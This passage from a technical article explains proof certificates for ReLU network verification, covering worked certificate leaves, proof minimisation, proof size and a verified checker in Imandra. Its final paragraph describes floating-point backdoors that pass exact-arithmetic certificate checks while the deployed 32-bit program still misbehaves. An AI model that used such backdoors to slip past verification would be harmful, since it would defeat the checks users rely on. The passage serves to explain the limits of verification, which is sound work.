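For the small network, suppose a verifier has shown that no allowed input gives y ≥ 2.5. The certificate needs three leaves:

| Case | Constraints to add, with multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | 1 × (h1 ≤ 0), 1 × (h2 ≤ 2) | y ≤ 2 |
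| First active, second inactive | 1 × (h1 ≤ 2), 1 × (h2 ≤ 0) | y ≤ 2 |
| Both active | 1 × (h1 ≤ x1 + x2), 1 × (h2 ≤ x1 − x2), 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

Each leaf also uses y = h1 + h2. Adding the assumption y ≥ 2.5 leaves 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible.

The bound h2 ≤ 2 is not one of the original constraints, so the certificate must prove it as a lemma. The limits x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1 give x1 − x2 ≤ 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 has an output of at most 2.

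The checker confirms that every split covers both states of a neuron, then does the arithmetic for each lemma and leaf. It doesn't need to search, solve a linear programme or divide. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong "unsat", a leaf will fail the check and the checker will warn the user. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes using exact fractions, so that users don't have to trust the solver's arithmetic.

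### The size of proofs

Certificates can be very large because the number of cases can double with each level of splits. The coNP-hardness described in the first section means that no method is likely to avoid this for every network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that producing proofs uses much more memory and slows the verifier, which has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support.

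A verifier also records many lemmas that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing them. The method uses the multipliers in each leaf to identify the lemmas that supply a bound used there, then keeps those lemmas and any others they depend on. In the small network, the case with both neurons active needs neither h1 ≤ 2 nor h2 ≤ 2. A further step searches for a smaller set of lemmas that still proves each result.

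The best version reduced average proof size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The extra time is worthwhile for a proof that someone will store or check repeatedly, but the shortened proof still has to cover every leaf, so its size can still grow exponentially.

### A verified checker

The original checker for Marabou's certificates was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, so it could itself contain errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so they could prove in the same system that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root of the tree have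 no solution.

On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long on average as the original verification and checking. That may be acceptable for a single safety-critical network, but it would be a heavy burden on a competition with thousands of queries. VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal.

### What a checked proof leaves unproved

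The theorem by Desmartin and colleagues takes the constraints that the checker receives as given. It doesn't show that Marabou translated the network file and the property into those constraints correctly. If an engineer wrote 3.25 metres where the requirement was 2.25, the certificate would be valid for the wrong property. Users also have to trust Imandra and the computer that runs the checker.

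The constraints describe the real-number network, so exact checking can't detect the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built. A certificate for the altered small network, whose output is y + 1 − D, would pass every check because D is exactly 1 in real arithmetic, but the 32-bit program would still output 3 at (1, 0).
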